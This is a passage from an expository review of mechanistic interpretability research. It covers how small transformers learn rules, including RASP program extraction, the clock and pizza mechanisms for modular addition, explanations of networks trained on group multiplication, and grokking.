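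Yang, Veseli and colleagues (2026), in *Algebraic Decomposition Theory for Transformer Length Generalization*, worked out exactly which of the languages that finite automata recognise have C-RASP programs. Their criterion separates some very similar languages, such as the strings built from the blocks "ab" and "bbaa" and the strings built from "ab" and "aabb". Transformers differ sharply in how well they handle longer strings from these two languages. Across a broad set of languages, membership in C-RASP predicted length generalisation better than earlier classifications did.

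*Putting Transformer Theories to the Test* (Altabaa, Schnabel and Tomlinson, 2026) ran a wider test, comparing seven theories with the behaviour of small transformers. C-RASP made the right prediction about length generalisation for 13 of 16 tasks, more than any other theory. It wrongly ruled out copying whatever followed an earlier occurrence of the current token, as in the "Aunt Sally" example, because counting can't easily imitate attention that depends on content. Some transformers managed this at lengths up to eight times those in training. C-RASP also wrongly predicted success on two tasks with nested brackets.

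Parity shows why a correct prediction is weak evidence about mechanism. Altabaa and colleagues trained transformers on 65,536 examples of eight-bit strings, and the models got 50–59% of a sample of those examples right. C-RASP correctly predicts failure because it can't express parity. But the models failed to fit even the short strings they had seen, which suggests a difficulty in training. Success is also ambiguous, since correct answers on long strings show only that the network conforms to a rule over a wider range. Determining whether it carries out a short program requires examining its internal computation.

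### Translating a trained transformer

Huang, Bakalova and colleagues (2026), in *Discovering Interpretable Algorithms by Decompiling Transformers to RASP*, extracted programs from small transformers that had the same design as GPT-2, an older language model, and were each trained in the standard way on a single task. Their dialect, D-RASP (decompiled RASP), keeps the select, aggregate and elementwise operations but gives each pair of positions a score instead of a yes or no. The softmax function turns these scores into weights that add up to 1, as in real attention.

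The translation depends on the residual stream being a sum. Before the first layer, each position holds a token vector plus a position vector. An attention score multiplies the sum at one position by the sum at another, so it expands into four terms, just as (w + x)(y + z) does. One term relates token to token, one relates position to position, and two relate a token to a position. Each term becomes a separate select line with its own matrix. The rows and columns of these matrices stand for tokens or positions, so a researcher can look up how strongly the token "b" attends to the token "a" without interpreting any hidden units.

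Layer normalisation gets in the way. This step rescales the residual stream before each attention or MLP layer:

(x − mean) / (standard deviation) × γ + β

The standard deviation depends on everything in the stream at that position, so the contributions no longer separate. Huang's group therefore assumed that a constant could take its place:

(x − mean) × γ′ + β

Huang and colleagues call this the linear layer-norm assumption. They proved that if it holds exactly, some D-RASP program computes the same function as the transformer. Earlier work had found that fine-tuning could make language models satisfy the assumption with little loss of performance.

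That program is usually far too long to read, because every path through the network gets its own variable. In a model with four heads per layer, a variable can skip the attention layer or pass through any of the four heads, and each of the five results can then skip the MLP layer or pass through it. Each layer multiplies the number of variables by ten, from 2 at the input to 20,000 after four layers. The number of lines grows even faster, because attention compares every pair of variables. The program for a one-layer model has 56 lines, and the program for a four-layer model has 16,201,616.

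Every model that meets the assumption therefore has an exact program, including any that rely on many special cases. The existence of this program, like that of the lists in Aizawa's argument, shows very little. The important finding is that some of these models also have a short program.

### Shortening the program

To extract a program from a transformer, Huang's group put an adjustable gate on each connection between components. Closing a gate ablated the connection by replacing its signal with a constant. A training procedure then closed as many gates as it could while keeping the output close to the original model's. Writing out 16 million lines and testing each one was infeasible, so the group started with connections between whole heads and MLP layers, then separated the surviving connections into paths, and finally pruned individual select lines.

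Next, they tried to replace what was left with simple operations from a prepared library. One selects positions that hold the same token, another selects the position just before the current one, and another keeps only the largest entry in a vector. These replacements covered 34% of the select operations, 30% of the operations that produce output scores and 19% of the MLP operations in the published programs. The researchers interpreted the rest by inspecting matrices and sample inputs, so the extraction was only partly automatic.

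A program counted as a success if it matched the model on at least 90% of inputs up to length 150. Matching on an input meant giving the model's answer at every position that counted in training, even if that answer was wrong. When several programs passed, the researchers chose the shortest. A couple of the published programs miss this standard in their final form. One, for a counting task, matched the model on 94% of inputs before the library replacements and 86% afterwards.

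### The recovered programs

The experiments covered 11 algorithmic tasks, such as sorting and copying, and 17 formal languages. The models had up to four layers and were trained on inputs of up to 50 tokens. Huang's group counted a model as length-generalising if it was at least 90% accurate at lengths 101–150, and for each task they kept the model that did best on longer inputs.

| | Tasks whose best model length-generalised | Programs found for these | Other tasks | Programs found for these |
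|---|---|---|---|---|
| Algorithmic tasks | 8 | 8 | 3 | 0 |
| Formal languages | 14 | 9 | 3 | 0 |

The simplest program finds the most frequent letter in a string in three lines, and it closely resembles the hand-written one for "abbab". It averages the token vectors at all positions to get the share of each letter, then uses those shares as the scores for the answer, ignoring the markers for the start and end of the string. Huang's group recovered an equivalent program from a one-layer model and from the four-layer model whose exact translation had over 16 million lines. Neither model stores those three lines, so the rule is instantiated. The single aggregate line handles every letter of the alphabet, which makes it a good candidate for a causal common factor in Davies's sense.

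Another program copies a string in which no letter occurs twice, using the mechanism behind the "Aunt Sally" prediction. If the string is "dac" and the model has written "da", the program finds the position whose preceding letter was "a" and copies the "c" there. Researchers call this mechanism an induction head and have also found it in large language models. The program would fail if "a" occurred twice with different letters after it. A different program avoids this problem by matching the last two letters instead of one, which works for strings that repeat letters but never pairs of letters. The model trained to copy strings with arbitrary repeats failed on longer inputs.

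A third program uses averages instead of counts. The model had to predict which symbols may come next in a string of brackets nested at most four deep. The program calculates the shares of opening brackets, closing brackets and the marker that begins every string among the symbols so far. Each string has only one marker, so the marker's share represents a count of one. The program allows another opening bracket only while the share of opening brackets minus the share of closing brackets is less than four times the marker's share. After four opening brackets, the shares are 4/5 for opening brackets and 1/5 for the marker, so the program does not allow a fifth.

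The method has some freedom to improve on what it finds, because it adjusts constants and matrix entries along the way. But it didn't produce a tidy program for every model, which makes these successes more meaningful. Two models of the same size had to count from one number to another, writing 12, 13, 14, 15, 16 when given 12 and 16. They differed only in learning rate. One generalised to longer inputs and yielded a program, and the other did neither.

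The link between length generalisation and program extraction is slightly less clear across repeated training runs. Huang and colleagues trained ten models for each of the eight successful algorithmic tasks, changing only the random seed. Of the 80 models, 56 length-generalised and 56 yielded programs, but these were not all the same models. On the task of finding the more common bit in each of three interleaved strings, no model length-generalised, but two yielded programs. On the task of copying strings without repeated pairs of letters, all ten length-generalised, but only seven yielded programs.

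### What a failed extraction means

For the six tasks without length generalisation, the linear layer-norm assumption failed, so the extraction stopped early. That could mean the models had no short program, or that D-RASP couldn't express what they did. To check, Huang's group pruned models that failed the assumption, keeping their original layer normalisation. Most still needed dense connections, which makes it less likely that they had a short program D-RASP couldn't express.

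The 90% criterion may also have been too strict for some models. A model may give erratic answers outside the lengths it trained on, and the program had to reproduce those too. Huang's group therefore took six models that were nearly perfect up to length 50 but poor on the longest inputs, and required a match only up to length 50. Three then passed the layer-norm test and could be decompiled, but the other three still failed. A model can thus match a short program on familiar lengths and depart from it on longer ones, but it can also be almost perfect on familiar lengths without any short program that this method can find.

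Two of the method's failures on length-generalising models probably have different causes. The method found programs for brackets nested up to two, four and twelve deep but not three, although the depth-three model scored 100% at every length tested. It would be strange if depth three alone had no short program, so the layer-norm assumption is the more likely cause. The other model had to recognise strings in which the last 0 is followed only by 2s. It also scored 100%, although, according to theory, C-RASP can't express this language. Huang's group suspect that their random test strings were too easy to expose the model's mistakes. The failed extraction may therefore be better evidence about the model's mechanism than its perfect score.

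Whether a model passes a test of length generalisation also depends on how long the test inputs are. Huang's model for brackets nested four deep was trained on lengths up to 50 and was 98.3% accurate at lengths 101–150. Altabaa's group trained models on a similar task at lengths up to 32 and tested them at lengths up to 256. None of the 27 combinations of model size and position encoding stayed above 90% accuracy throughout.

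How a model encodes positions also matters. D-RASP extraction works on models that learn a separate vector for each absolute position, but most current language models encode positions differently. Altabaa and colleagues found that no single encoding worked for all their tasks. For brackets nested to any depth, only a model with no position encoding generalised to the longest strings, and only with one of five random seeds.

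Language models are larger than these networks and also learn many tasks at once. Huang and colleagues doubt that a short program could describe a whole language model, but they suggest that such a model might contain short programs for particular tasks. Experiments on small transformers can't show which tasks those would be. In Altabaa's experiments, small models learned to find the more common of two symbols in long strings, but none of the five pretrained language models could do it reliably at length 128 when they had to answer without intermediate reasoning. The three-line program for the most frequent letter would solve that task, but a language model doesn't necessarily learn that program even if it could run it.

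## Networks trained on modular arithmetic and group multiplication

The most complete explanations of trained networks are for tasks even simpler than most of the ones Huang's group extracted programs from. One such task is addition modulo 113, where the numbers from 0 to 112 wrap around like the hours on a clock, on which 10 + 3 = 1. There are only 12,769 pairs of inputs, so researchers can check an explanation against every pair, but they have still disagreed about what the networks compute.

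### Numbers as angles

In *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023) trained a one-layer transformer on 30% of these pairs. The network first memorised the training pairs and only much later began to answer the remaining pairs correctly, a pattern called grokking. Nanda's group then worked out how the trained network computed its answers.

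On their account, the network places each number on a circle. The number a gets the angle wa, where w = 2πk/113 and the frequency k is a whole number. The token vector for a contains cos(wa) and sin(wa), which fix its point on the circle. The attention and MLP layers then combine the points for a and b according to two identities from school trigonometry:

cos(w(a + b)) = cos(wa) cos(wb) − sin(wa) sin(wb)

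sin(w(a + b)) = sin(wa) cos(wb) + cos(wa) sin(wb)

The last step gives every possible answer c a score, called a logit:

cos(w(a + b)) cos(wc) + sin(w(a + b)) sin(wc) = cos(w(a + b − c))

This step needs only a weighted sum, because cos(wc) and sin(wc) can be fixed weights. The score reaches its maximum of 1 when c is the correct answer.

For 3 + 5 modulo 7 at frequency 1, the number 3 lies at (−0.90, 0.43) and 5 at (−0.22, −0.97). The trigonometric identities combine them into (0.62, 0.78), the point for 1. The answer 1 therefore scores 1, while 0 and 2 score about 0.62, 3 and 6 score −0.22, and 4 and 5 score −0.90.

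A single frequency works much less well modulo 113. The points are so close together that the nearest wrong answers score about 0.9985, which leaves a margin of only 0.0015. Changing the frequency only changes which wrong answers come closest. At a frequency of 14, for example, they are the numbers 8 places away, because 14 × 8 = 112, one short of a full turn. The network could widen the margin by multiplying all its scores by several thousand, but that would take large weights, which the training penalised.

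Nanda's network instead added the scores from five frequencies (14, 35, 41, 42 and 52). A wrong answer that scores close to the correct one at one frequency usually scores much lower at others. If all five counted equally, the correct answer would score 5 and the answers next to it about −2. The highest-scoring wrong answers, 16 places away, would score about 2.6, so the correct answer's margin over the closest wrong answer would be more than 1,500 times as large as with one frequency.

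The weights fit this account closely. The matrix that turns the MLP activations into scores consists almost entirely of ten directions, a cosine and a sine for each frequency. Sums of the five predicted waves explain 95% of the variation in the scores. When Nanda's group removed any of the five frequencies from the scores, the loss (the measure of error that training reduces) increased greatly, and removing everything else lowered it by 70%. Keeping only the ten directions in the MLP activations halved the loss, while removing them made the network do worse than random guessing.

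The 70% improvement is small in absolute terms because the original loss was only 0.00000024. More importantly, the network didn't need anything outside the description. Nanda's group had shown that the MLP layer produces the right products, but didn't explain how units that only add and apply ReLU could do so. Yip, Agrawal and colleagues (2024) pointed out this gap in *Modular addition without black-boxes*.

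### The pizza procedure

*The Clock and the Pizza* (Zhong, Liu et al., 2023) calls Nanda's procedure the clock and describes a second one. The clock has to multiply numbers that depend on *a* by numbers that depend on *b*. Ordinary attention can do this because it multiplies information from one position by a weight that depends on other positions. An attention layer whose weights are all fixed at the same value can only add.

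Such a network can still average the points for a and b. All pairs with the same sum have midpoints on the same line through the centre of the circle, so the network has to find out which line the midpoint is on. The regions around these lines look like slices of pizza. To tell them apart, the network needs absolute values instead of products, and two ReLU units can supply an absolute value. The resulting score for c is approximately

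|cos(w(a − b)/2)| × cos(w(a + b − c))

The first factor is the midpoint's distance from the centre, and the second is the clock's score. The pizza procedure therefore gives weaker scores when a and b are far apart on the circle, and it fails completely when they are opposite. On a clock face, the pairs (1, 7) and (2, 8) have different sums, but both midpoints lie at the centre. The network has to use other frequencies to tell such pairs apart.

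Zhong's group compared two networks for addition modulo 59, one with constant attention and one with ordinary attention. When they isolated a single circle in the first, the pizza formula explained 99% of the variation in its scores and the clock formula about 75%. The network got 32.8% of sums right with only that circle, failing when the two numbers being added differed by particular amounts, and 91.4% right with three circles. The network with ordinary attention got 100% right with three circles, and its accuracy didn't depend on the difference between the numbers.

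Zhong and colleagues mixed constant and ordinary attention in different proportions to find out what determines which procedure a network learns. Networks with mostly constant attention tended to use the pizza procedure, and those with mostly ordinary attention tended to use the clock, with a sharp transition between the two. Wider networks needed a larger share of ordinary attention to use the clock. They suggested that extra width helps the linear layers more than it helps attention.

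These results cover only networks that arrange numbers in circles. By Zhong's strict criterion, 34% of the one-layer transformers did so, but only 6–12% of those with two to four layers. Some of the others arranged the numbers along a line or a more complicated curve, and Zhong's group left a detailed analysis of their procedures to later work. Many networks therefore learned even this simple task accurately in ways that nobody had fully explained.

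### One description for both

Researchers later looked for features that the clock and pizza networks share. McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues (2025) found in *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* that nearly every first-layer neuron receives a wave in a plus a wave in b, both of the same frequency. A toy network for addition modulo 7, with one neuron for each number p, shows how such neurons can add. Neuron p receives cos(w(a − p)) + cos(w(b − p)), applies ReLU, and adds to the score for each answer c in proportion to cos(w(c − 2p)). For 3 + 5, only three neurons are active.

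| Contribution to answer | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neuron 3 | 0.48 | −0.17 | −0.70 | −0.70 | −0.17 | 0.48 | 0.78 |
| Neuron 4 | 0.78 | 1.25 | 0.78 | −0.28 | −1.12 | −1.12 | −0.28 |
| Neuron 5 | −0.70 | −0.17 | 0.48 | 0.78 | 0.48 | −0.17 | −0.70 |
| Total | 0.56 | 0.90 | 0.56 | −0.20 | −0.81 | −0.81 | −0.20 |

Neuron 3 favours 6, which is 3 + 3, and neuron 5 favours 3, which is 5 + 5 modulo 7. Both answers are wrong, but the neurons' combined scores have exactly the same shape as the cosine scores given earlier for 3 + 5, multiplied by 0.90. The combined scores also depend on the difference between the inputs, as in the pizza procedure, so the same seven neurons give the answer 1 a score of 1.45 for 4 + 4 but only 0.32 for 6 + 2. Yip and colleagues treat this kind of sum as numerical integration, in which samples at many angles approximate a smooth curve.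 *On the Mechanism and Dynamics of Modular Addition* (2026) describes the sum as majority voting and finds the same relation between the wave a neuron receives and the answers it favours.

McCracken and colleagues compare the whole procedure to the Chinese remainder theorem, by which the remainders on division by 7 and 13 identify any number from 0 to 90. If the remainders are 3 and 10, for example, the number is 10. The prime number 113 can't be split in this way. But at a frequency of 14, numbers 8 apart lie almost at the same point on the circle, so a neuron that responds most to 50 responds nearly as strongly to 42 and 58. The researchers call such a set of numbers an approximate coset. Each frequency gives high scores to one of these sets, and only the correct answer scores highly at every frequency.

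This account also predicts how many frequencies a network needs. If the frequencies are random and count equally, McCracken's bound implies that four are enough modulo 113 for at least a 50% chance of a margin above 0.4, and six are enough for a modulus ten times as large. In the group's experiments, the number of frequencies grew roughly with the logarithm of the modulus, in networks with and without attention. The group can't explain the one exception, networks with one hidden layer and no trainable token vectors, where the number of frequencies was about half the modulus.

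Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues (2025), in *On the geometry and topology of representations*, went further and argued that the clock doesn't arise naturally. They examined hundreds of trained networks and models that Zhong's group had published. In both the supposed pizza and clock networks, the inputs to the first-layer neurons of one frequency formed the same flat disc, which is what averaging two points on a circle produces. Networks that received the two numbers side by side instead formed a doughnut shape in four dimensions, which flattens into the disc.

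However, Zhong's group had measured a real difference in the outputs, since their clock network's scores depended much less on a − b. Two networks can share a first step and an overall strategy but still differ in which inputs they handle least well. McCracken's account is enough to predict how many frequencies a network will use, but predicting which sums a damaged network would get wrong requires the more detailed description.

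*A Mechanistic Study of Algorithmic Generalization in Diffusion Models on Modular Arithmetic* (2026) also found periodic features and the trigonometric identities in an image-generating model trained to add numbers shown as pictures. *Probability-Signature Dynamics* (2026) derives the waves from the statistics of the training data, although its analysis covers only the dominant terms during part of training. If this is right, the waves come from the structure of addition and are not specific to transformers.

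### The dispute over permutations

Modular addition is one example of a group, a collection of operations in which any two combine into a third and each has an inverse that undoes it. Another is S5, the 120 ways of rearranging five cards. A network is given two rearrangements and has to identify the result of doing one after the other. Three research teams studied small networks trained on this task, and each gave a different explanation of how the networks do it.

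Chughtai, Chan and Nanda (2023), in *A Toy Model of Universality*, extended the trigonometric account to other groups. A group representation assigns a matrix to each element of the group, so that multiplying two matrices corresponds to combining their elements. Chughtai and colleagues proposed that the network looks up the matrices for its two inputs, multiplies them, and compares the product with the matrix for each possible answer. For modular addition, the matrices are rotations and the comparison gives 2 cos(w(a + b − c)), so Nanda's procedure is a special case.

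The evidence from Chughtai's group looked strong. In their main S5 network, two representations explained 84.8% of the variation in the scores. They recovered the product matrices from the activations almost perfectly, and replacing the neurons with those matrices lowered the loss by 70%. Removing the component corresponding to the main product matrix destroyed performance. But that component accounted for only about 11% of the variation in the main group of neurons, and the group didn't trace how ReLU units multiply matrices with 16 entries.

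In *Grokking Group Multiplication with Cosets*, Stander, Yu and colleagues (2023) used the same set-up and found no evidence of matrix multiplication, apart from a simple case with single numbers. They found neurons that test where a card ends up. For example, a neuron might test whether two rearrangements, one after the other, move the card in position 5 to position 1. The first rearrangement moves that card to some position, and the second moves the card in some position to position 1. The card from position 5 ends up in position 1 only if those two positions are the same.

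The neuron can check this by giving the five middle positions the values 4, 2, 0, −2 and −4. It adds the value for the first rearrangement and subtracts the value for the second. If the result is zero, the card reaches position 1. If the result is positive, the neuron activates and lowers the scores of answers that put the card there. ReLU sets negative results to zero, so the network needs more neurons with other values. Twenty-five such tests, one for each pair of starting and final positions, are enough to identify any rearrangement. Each test depends on a coset, which here is the set of rearrangements that move a particular card to a particular position.

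Over 99% of the neurons in Stander's 228 networks showed some grouping by cosets, and in most of those neurons the grouping was almost exact. Stander and colleagues also tested the coset account by intervening on the network. Reversing the sign of one input's contribution reduced accuracy to 0%, while reversing both left it at 100%, since two values that cancel still cancel. Replacing ReLU with the absolute value, which would keep the network from discarding negative results, lowered the loss further. The matrix account doesn't predict this. The researchers said they had completely reverse-engineered the network, but also warned that confidence is hard to justify even on such a well-understood task.

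*Towards a unified and verified understanding of group-operation networks* (Wu, Jaburi and colleagues, 2024) showed that both earlier teams had found real properties of individual neurons but had missed how the neurons work together. In the main representation of S5, the matrices rearrange five evenly spaced vectors in four dimensions, just as the group's operations rearrange five cards. The network has at least one neuron for each ordered pair of these vectors, so a full circuit needs at least 25 neurons. Each neuron's weights come from a representation and are constant on cosets, so they fit both earlier descriptions. Summing over all 25 pairs gives the correct answer the highest score.

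This also explains why Chughtai's networks learned one four-dimensional representation much more often than another. For the less common one, the smallest suitable set has ten vectors instead of five, so the representation requires 100 neurons.

### Proving that an explanation is good enough

Wu's group repeated Stander's interventions on a network that they knew didn't fit the coset account, and the results still seemed to support that account. They wanted a stricter test, so they used a method from Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024), *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, which turns an explanation of a network into a guarantee about its accuracy.

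The method starts by building an idealised network that follows the explanation exactly. Wu's idealised network treats all 14,400 pairs of inputs alike, so running it once gives the margin between the right answer and the highest-scoring wrong one. A program then calculates the largest possible difference between the scores of the real and idealised networks for each pair. If the margin is larger than this difference, the real network must answer that pair correctly. If the explanation is wrong or incomplete, the difference will usually be too large for the program to prove anything, but the program can never overstate the network's accuracy.

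Running the real network on every pair would give its exact accuracy without any explanation, so the proof must also require less computation than this exhaustive check. *Evaluating Explanations* (2025) says the method assesses both the accuracy and the simplicity of an explanation.

Wu and colleagues trained 100 networks on S5. Their method took an average of 0.75 seconds per network, compared with 2.20 seconds for the exhaustive check. It guaranteed at least 95% accuracy for 45 networks, but guaranteed nothing for about half, although those networks were accurate. Closer inspection showed that 45 networks departed from the explanation, for example by lacking neurons for some pairs of vectors. The coset account gave a guarantee of 0% for every network.

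That last result doesn't refute the coset account, because Wu's group had to translate an informal explanation into a calculation, and they admit that some of their assumptions may have been too pessimistic. A high guarantee is much stronger evidence than a low one, but it is hard to obtain for larger networks. Gross and colleagues found that small unstructured errors add up across a network until the guarantee becomes useless, and they tested only a one-layer transformer that finds the largest number in a list.

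### A rule carried by many neurons

A trigonometric procedure spread over hundreds of neurons could count as a rule or as a lawful pattern of activation. Davies's test for a rule asks whether one internal state explains all the cases. Nanda's network uses five frequencies, and for each frequency w, every sum passes through the same pair of directions, which encode cos(w(a + b)) and sin(w(a + b)). These two values give a point on a circle. If a researcher rotated the point for each frequency by the angle that corresponds to adding 1, the network should answer one too high for all 12,769 input pairs. Each pair of directions is therefore a good candidate for a causal common factor, and the network instantiates the rule without representing it explicitly.

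Individual neurons don't pass the test. Removing neuron 4 from the toy network makes 4 and 5 tie as the top answers for 3 + 5, but has no effect on 6 + 2, where that neuron was inactive. At this level, addition looks like a soft law, because removing a neuron damages some sums more than others and neurons often favour wrong answers. A single circle in a pizza network also follows the rule only for some differences between a and b. These exceptions disappear when the network adds several circles together, much as Smolensky expected hard rules to emerge from many soft constraints. The network therefore has both a rule and a lawful pattern, and researchers can see the rule only when they describe the activations in terms of waves.

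Researchers could interpret these networks because the mathematics of waves and groups already existed. The tasks also favour exact solutions. In addition modulo 113, every pair of numbers has one right answer and the same structure runs through the whole table without exceptions, so a network under pressure to keep its weights small can replace thousands of memorised answers with a few frequencies. By contrast, an irregular English past tense such as "went" has to be memorised. The arithmetic rule still has a narrow range. A network with tokens only for 0 to 112 can't receive the number 113, so its success on new cases shows only that it can complete a finite table.

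## Training conditions that produce rule-like mechanisms

Nanda's network already answered its training sums correctly before it learned the trigonometric procedure, so improving training accuracy can't explain the change. Researchers have looked for the cause by altering the training and observing which mechanism appears.

### When a rule costs less than a list

One likely cause is weight decay, a training penalty that pulls every weight towards zero. In *Explaining grokking through circuit efficiency*, Varma, Shah and colleagues (2023) point out that giving the correct answers higher scores lowers the loss but usually requires larger weights, which weight decay penalises. They call a circuit efficient if it produces high scores from small weights. When two circuits both answer every training example correctly, training can still reduce the total penalty by strengthening the more efficient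 one and weakening the other.

A memorising circuit has to store something extra for each new example, whereas a general procedure handles new examples without additional storage. Suppose, purely for illustration, that a general circuit uses 100 units of weight and that memorising uses 0.1 units per example.

| Training examples | Cost of memorising | Cost of the general circuit | Cheaper circuit |
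|---|---|---|---|
| 200 | 20 | 100 | Memorising |
| 1,000 | 100 | 100 | Neither |
| 3,000 | 300 | 100 | General |

The delay in grokking also requires the network to learn the general circuit more slowly than it memorises. Memorisation then comes first, and the general circuit replaces it later if there are enough examples.

Varma and colleagues tested this on addition modulo 113. To isolate memorisation, they trained networks on random answers, which left no rule to find. As the training set grew, these networks needed larger weights to reach the same scores, but networks that used the trigonometric procedure did not. The theory also predicted an effect that nobody had reported, "ungrokking", in which a network that has learned the general procedure goes back to memorising if training continues on too few examples. The experiments confirmed this. Below a critical number of examples, accuracy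 on the other sums fell from 100% to nearly zero, and the strength of the weight decay barely affected where the fall occurred. Near that number, at least six of 200 networks ended up partway between memorising and generalising, including one that reached 83% on new sums.

However, weight decay can't be the whole explanation. *Two Speeds of Learning* (2026) describes earlier experiments in which networks grokked modular addition without it, while their weights grew. Singh, Belilovsky and Aljundi (2025), in *When Data Falls Short*, also report generalisation with growing weights and no weight decay. But in their clearest cases, the network learned from the output probabilities of another network that had already grokked a similar task, and those probabilities may have favoured the general solution. Varma and colleagues suspect that gradient descent has some bias towards efficient circuits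 even without weight decay. Their theory also assumes that the possible circuits fall into two groups, efficient general ones and inefficient memorising ones, with nothing in between. They don't expect this split in language models, which combine many circuits of varying efficiency.

### A test for abstract roles

In *What drives the emergence of symbolic mechanisms in large language models?*, Li and Webb (2026) varied the training data much more widely and tested the model's internals for a rule. Their task has two rules, ABA and ABB. The model reads one complete example and the first two tokens of another, then predicts the third.

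| Complete example | Start of the next one | Rule | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| fox cup fox | hat pen | ABA | hat |
| fox cup cup | hat pen | ABB | pen |

The real tokens were arbitrary and newly selected for each prompt, so in the basic version no token indicated the rule. Most of the models used the 12-layer design of GPT-2 Small. In a trained model, three attention heads in an early layer attended from the third token to its earlier copy. Their output depended mainly on whether that copy was in first or second place, and hardly at all on which token it was. Later layers used this information to choose between "hat" and "pen". Large language models apply such rules through a three-stage mechanism, and these small models reproduced only the first stage.

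To test whether a model relied on such a state, Li and Webb averaged its activations at the third token over 1,000 ABA prompts and 1,000 ABB prompts built from the same tokens. The difference between the two averages should represent only the change of rule, not particular tokens. They then added this difference to the activations at every layer for new ABA prompts and subtracted it for ABB prompts. The flip rate is the share of prompts on which the model then gave exactly the answer the other rule requires.

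This is close to an ideal version of Davies's test, because one change has to flip the answers to hundreds of prompts with different tokens. A low flip rate is harder to interpret, because the model might apply the rule at another position or in a form that adding a vector doesn't change.

### Correct answers without the mechanism

Greater variety in the training data raised the flip rate in all four comparisons.

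| What varied | Less variety | Flip rate | More variety | Flip rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Number of training prompts | 200 | Near 0% | 100,000 | 100% |
| Share of tokens with a fixed role | 100% | Near 0% | 0% | 98% |
| Size of vocabulary | 50 | 0% | 500 or more | Near 100% |
| Number of rules, with a vocabulary of 100 | 2 | 5% | 10 | 95% |

The models trained on 200 prompts failed on new ones, so it is unsurprising that they lacked the mechanism. The other low flip rates are more important because those models answered new prompts of the familiar kind correctly, so their accuracy would not have shown that the mechanism was missing.

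If each token has a fixed role during training, a model can learn a shortcut. For example, if "fox" appears only in the A role, the model can learn that "fox" in third place means ABA, without comparing it with the tokens before it. Li and Webb tested for this shortcut by swapping the roles at test time. Models trained entirely on fixed roles failed with a vocabulary of 100 but passed with a much larger one, perhaps because comparing two tokens is easier to learn than thousands of separate roles.

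Even without fixed roles, a model trained on a small vocabulary could use a shortcut, learning separately which rule each example illustrates and still getting new prompts right. A vocabulary of 100 gives only 100 × 99 × 2 = 19,800 possible complete examples, so each appears about 100 times in two million training prompts, followed by different tokens. A vocabulary of 10,000 gives nearly 200 million possible examples, and two million prompts can cover only about 1% of them. The small-vocabulary models' test prompts therefore couldn't rule out a stored list of examples, though these counts don't prove that the models stored one.

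The comparison between two rules and ten is harder to interpret because pattern length also changed, from three tokens (ABA and ABB) to five (such as ABABA and ABCBA). The longer patterns may account for some of the increase from 5% to 95%.

Li and Webb measured the flip rates for small vocabularies when the models first became accurate. With much more training, these rates rose sharply, although accuracy had already levelled off. The mechanism seems to have changed while the answers stayed the same, unlike in ordinary grokking. These experiments used no weight decay, so some other feature of the training must have favoured the change.

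Spare capacity seems to have delayed learning of the rule. With a vocabulary of 50, the 12-layer model had a flip rate of 0% when its accuracy levelled off, but a two-layer model with less than a hundredth as many parameters had a flip rate of 96%. Li and Webb suggest that the small model lacked the capacity for the statistical solution. It took longer to learn the task, but it seems to have learned the rule without first learning the statistical solution.

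### Removing the transformer's special features

Transformers have several features that might favour such a mechanism, and Li and Webb removed them one at a time. One variant used different MLP weights at each position. Another made each attention head use the same projection to determine which tokens it attends to and what it copies from them. Both reached flip rates of 100%. A variant that replaced the usual multiplication of vectors in attention with a small learned network averaged about 90%. They also trained a plain MLP, with no attention, on all the token vectors joined into one long input. It reached a flip rate of 100% in all five runs, though it needed about 40,000 training steps to become fully accurate, compared with 20,000 for the transformer.

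A network therefore doesn't need attention to form a state that passes this test, at least on a task with five input tokens. The plain MLP still had some built-in structure, since it started from the same vector for "fox" wherever the word appeared. How the MLP carries out the rule is unknown, so the equal flip rates don't show that it works the same way as the transformer.

Li and Webb found a similar pattern on a task that resembles reading. Given "Alice friendly Bob tall Bob", the model should answer "tall". Language models can do this by giving each name and its description a shared internal label, then using the label to find the description when the name reappears. If a model does this, adding the difference between the two labels should make it give the other person's description. This worked in 100% of cases when any token in the training data could be either a name or a description,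 but in only 44% when every token had a fixed role. English is closer to the fixed case, since "Alice" is almost never a description. If the result carries over, models trained on ordinary text may be less likely to learn this mechanism than models trained on the most varied artificial data.

### Variety that helps and variety that hurts

Knowing that training data is more varied isn't enough to predict which mechanism a model will learn. In *From Shortcut to Induction Head*, Kawata, Song and colleagues (2025) studied a task in which a trigger token appears twice and the model has to copy the token that followed its first appearance. In training, the number of irrelevant tokens before the first trigger always equaled the number between the answer and the second trigger. For example, if the second trigger was at position 11, the answer was always at position 6. A model could learn such pairs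 of positions, or it could find the earlier trigger and copy the next token, as an induction head does.

Kawata and colleagues proved that a simplified one-layer transformer learns to match the trigger when the lengths of these stretches vary enough, because each pair of positions gets little training while matching helps every time. When the lengths vary too little, the model learns positions instead and fails on prompts with unequal stretches. However, using more different triggers makes matching harder to learn, since each trigger then contributes less to it.

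In two other studies, adding training data helped generalisation under some conditions and hurt it under others. *Type Diversity Enables Transformers to Generalise Compositionally* (2026) reports that adding 90 new verb-phrase constructions raised accuracy on new verbs from 3% to 14% when the training data contained little variety of verbs, but lowered it from 93% to 76% when the data contained a lot. In *Capability and Interpretability of Transformers on Multi-task Recurrence* (2026), a little data from a second rule could prevent a model from generalising on the first, while a larger amount could make generalisation possible.

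A model can also learn a general mechanism and then lose it, even when the training data stays the same. Gibson, Cui and Reddy (2026), in *Distinct mechanisms underlying in-context learning in transformers*, trained two-layer transformers on sequences from a fixed set of random processes, each with its own probabilities for which symbol follows which. With few processes, the models learned to recognise which one they were seeing and recall its probabilities. With many, they developed an induction head that estimates the probabilities from the sequence itself, which also works for new processes. With an intermediate number, the induction head appeared first and memorisation later replaced it.

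This change from a general rule to memorisation is the reverse of grokking, and a difference between the tasks helps explain why. In modular addition, the memorising and generalising circuits can both answer all the training sums, so the more efficient one has an advantage. Here, memorisation gives better predictions on the training data, because a model that recognises a familiar process needs less of the sequence to predict what follows. Gibson and colleagues infer that the induction head persists indefinitely only when there are too many processes for the network to store.

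### Rules and exemplars

An older way to look for rules relies on behaviour alone. Chan, Dasgupta and colleagues (2022) used such a test in *Transformers generalize differently from information stored in context vs weights*. A learner is told that red circles and blue circles are called "dax" and blue squares are called "wif", and then has to name a red square. Someone who follows the simplest rule goes by shape and answers "wif". Someone who compares the red square with remembered examples is torn, because it shares its colour with the red circles and its shape with the blue squares.

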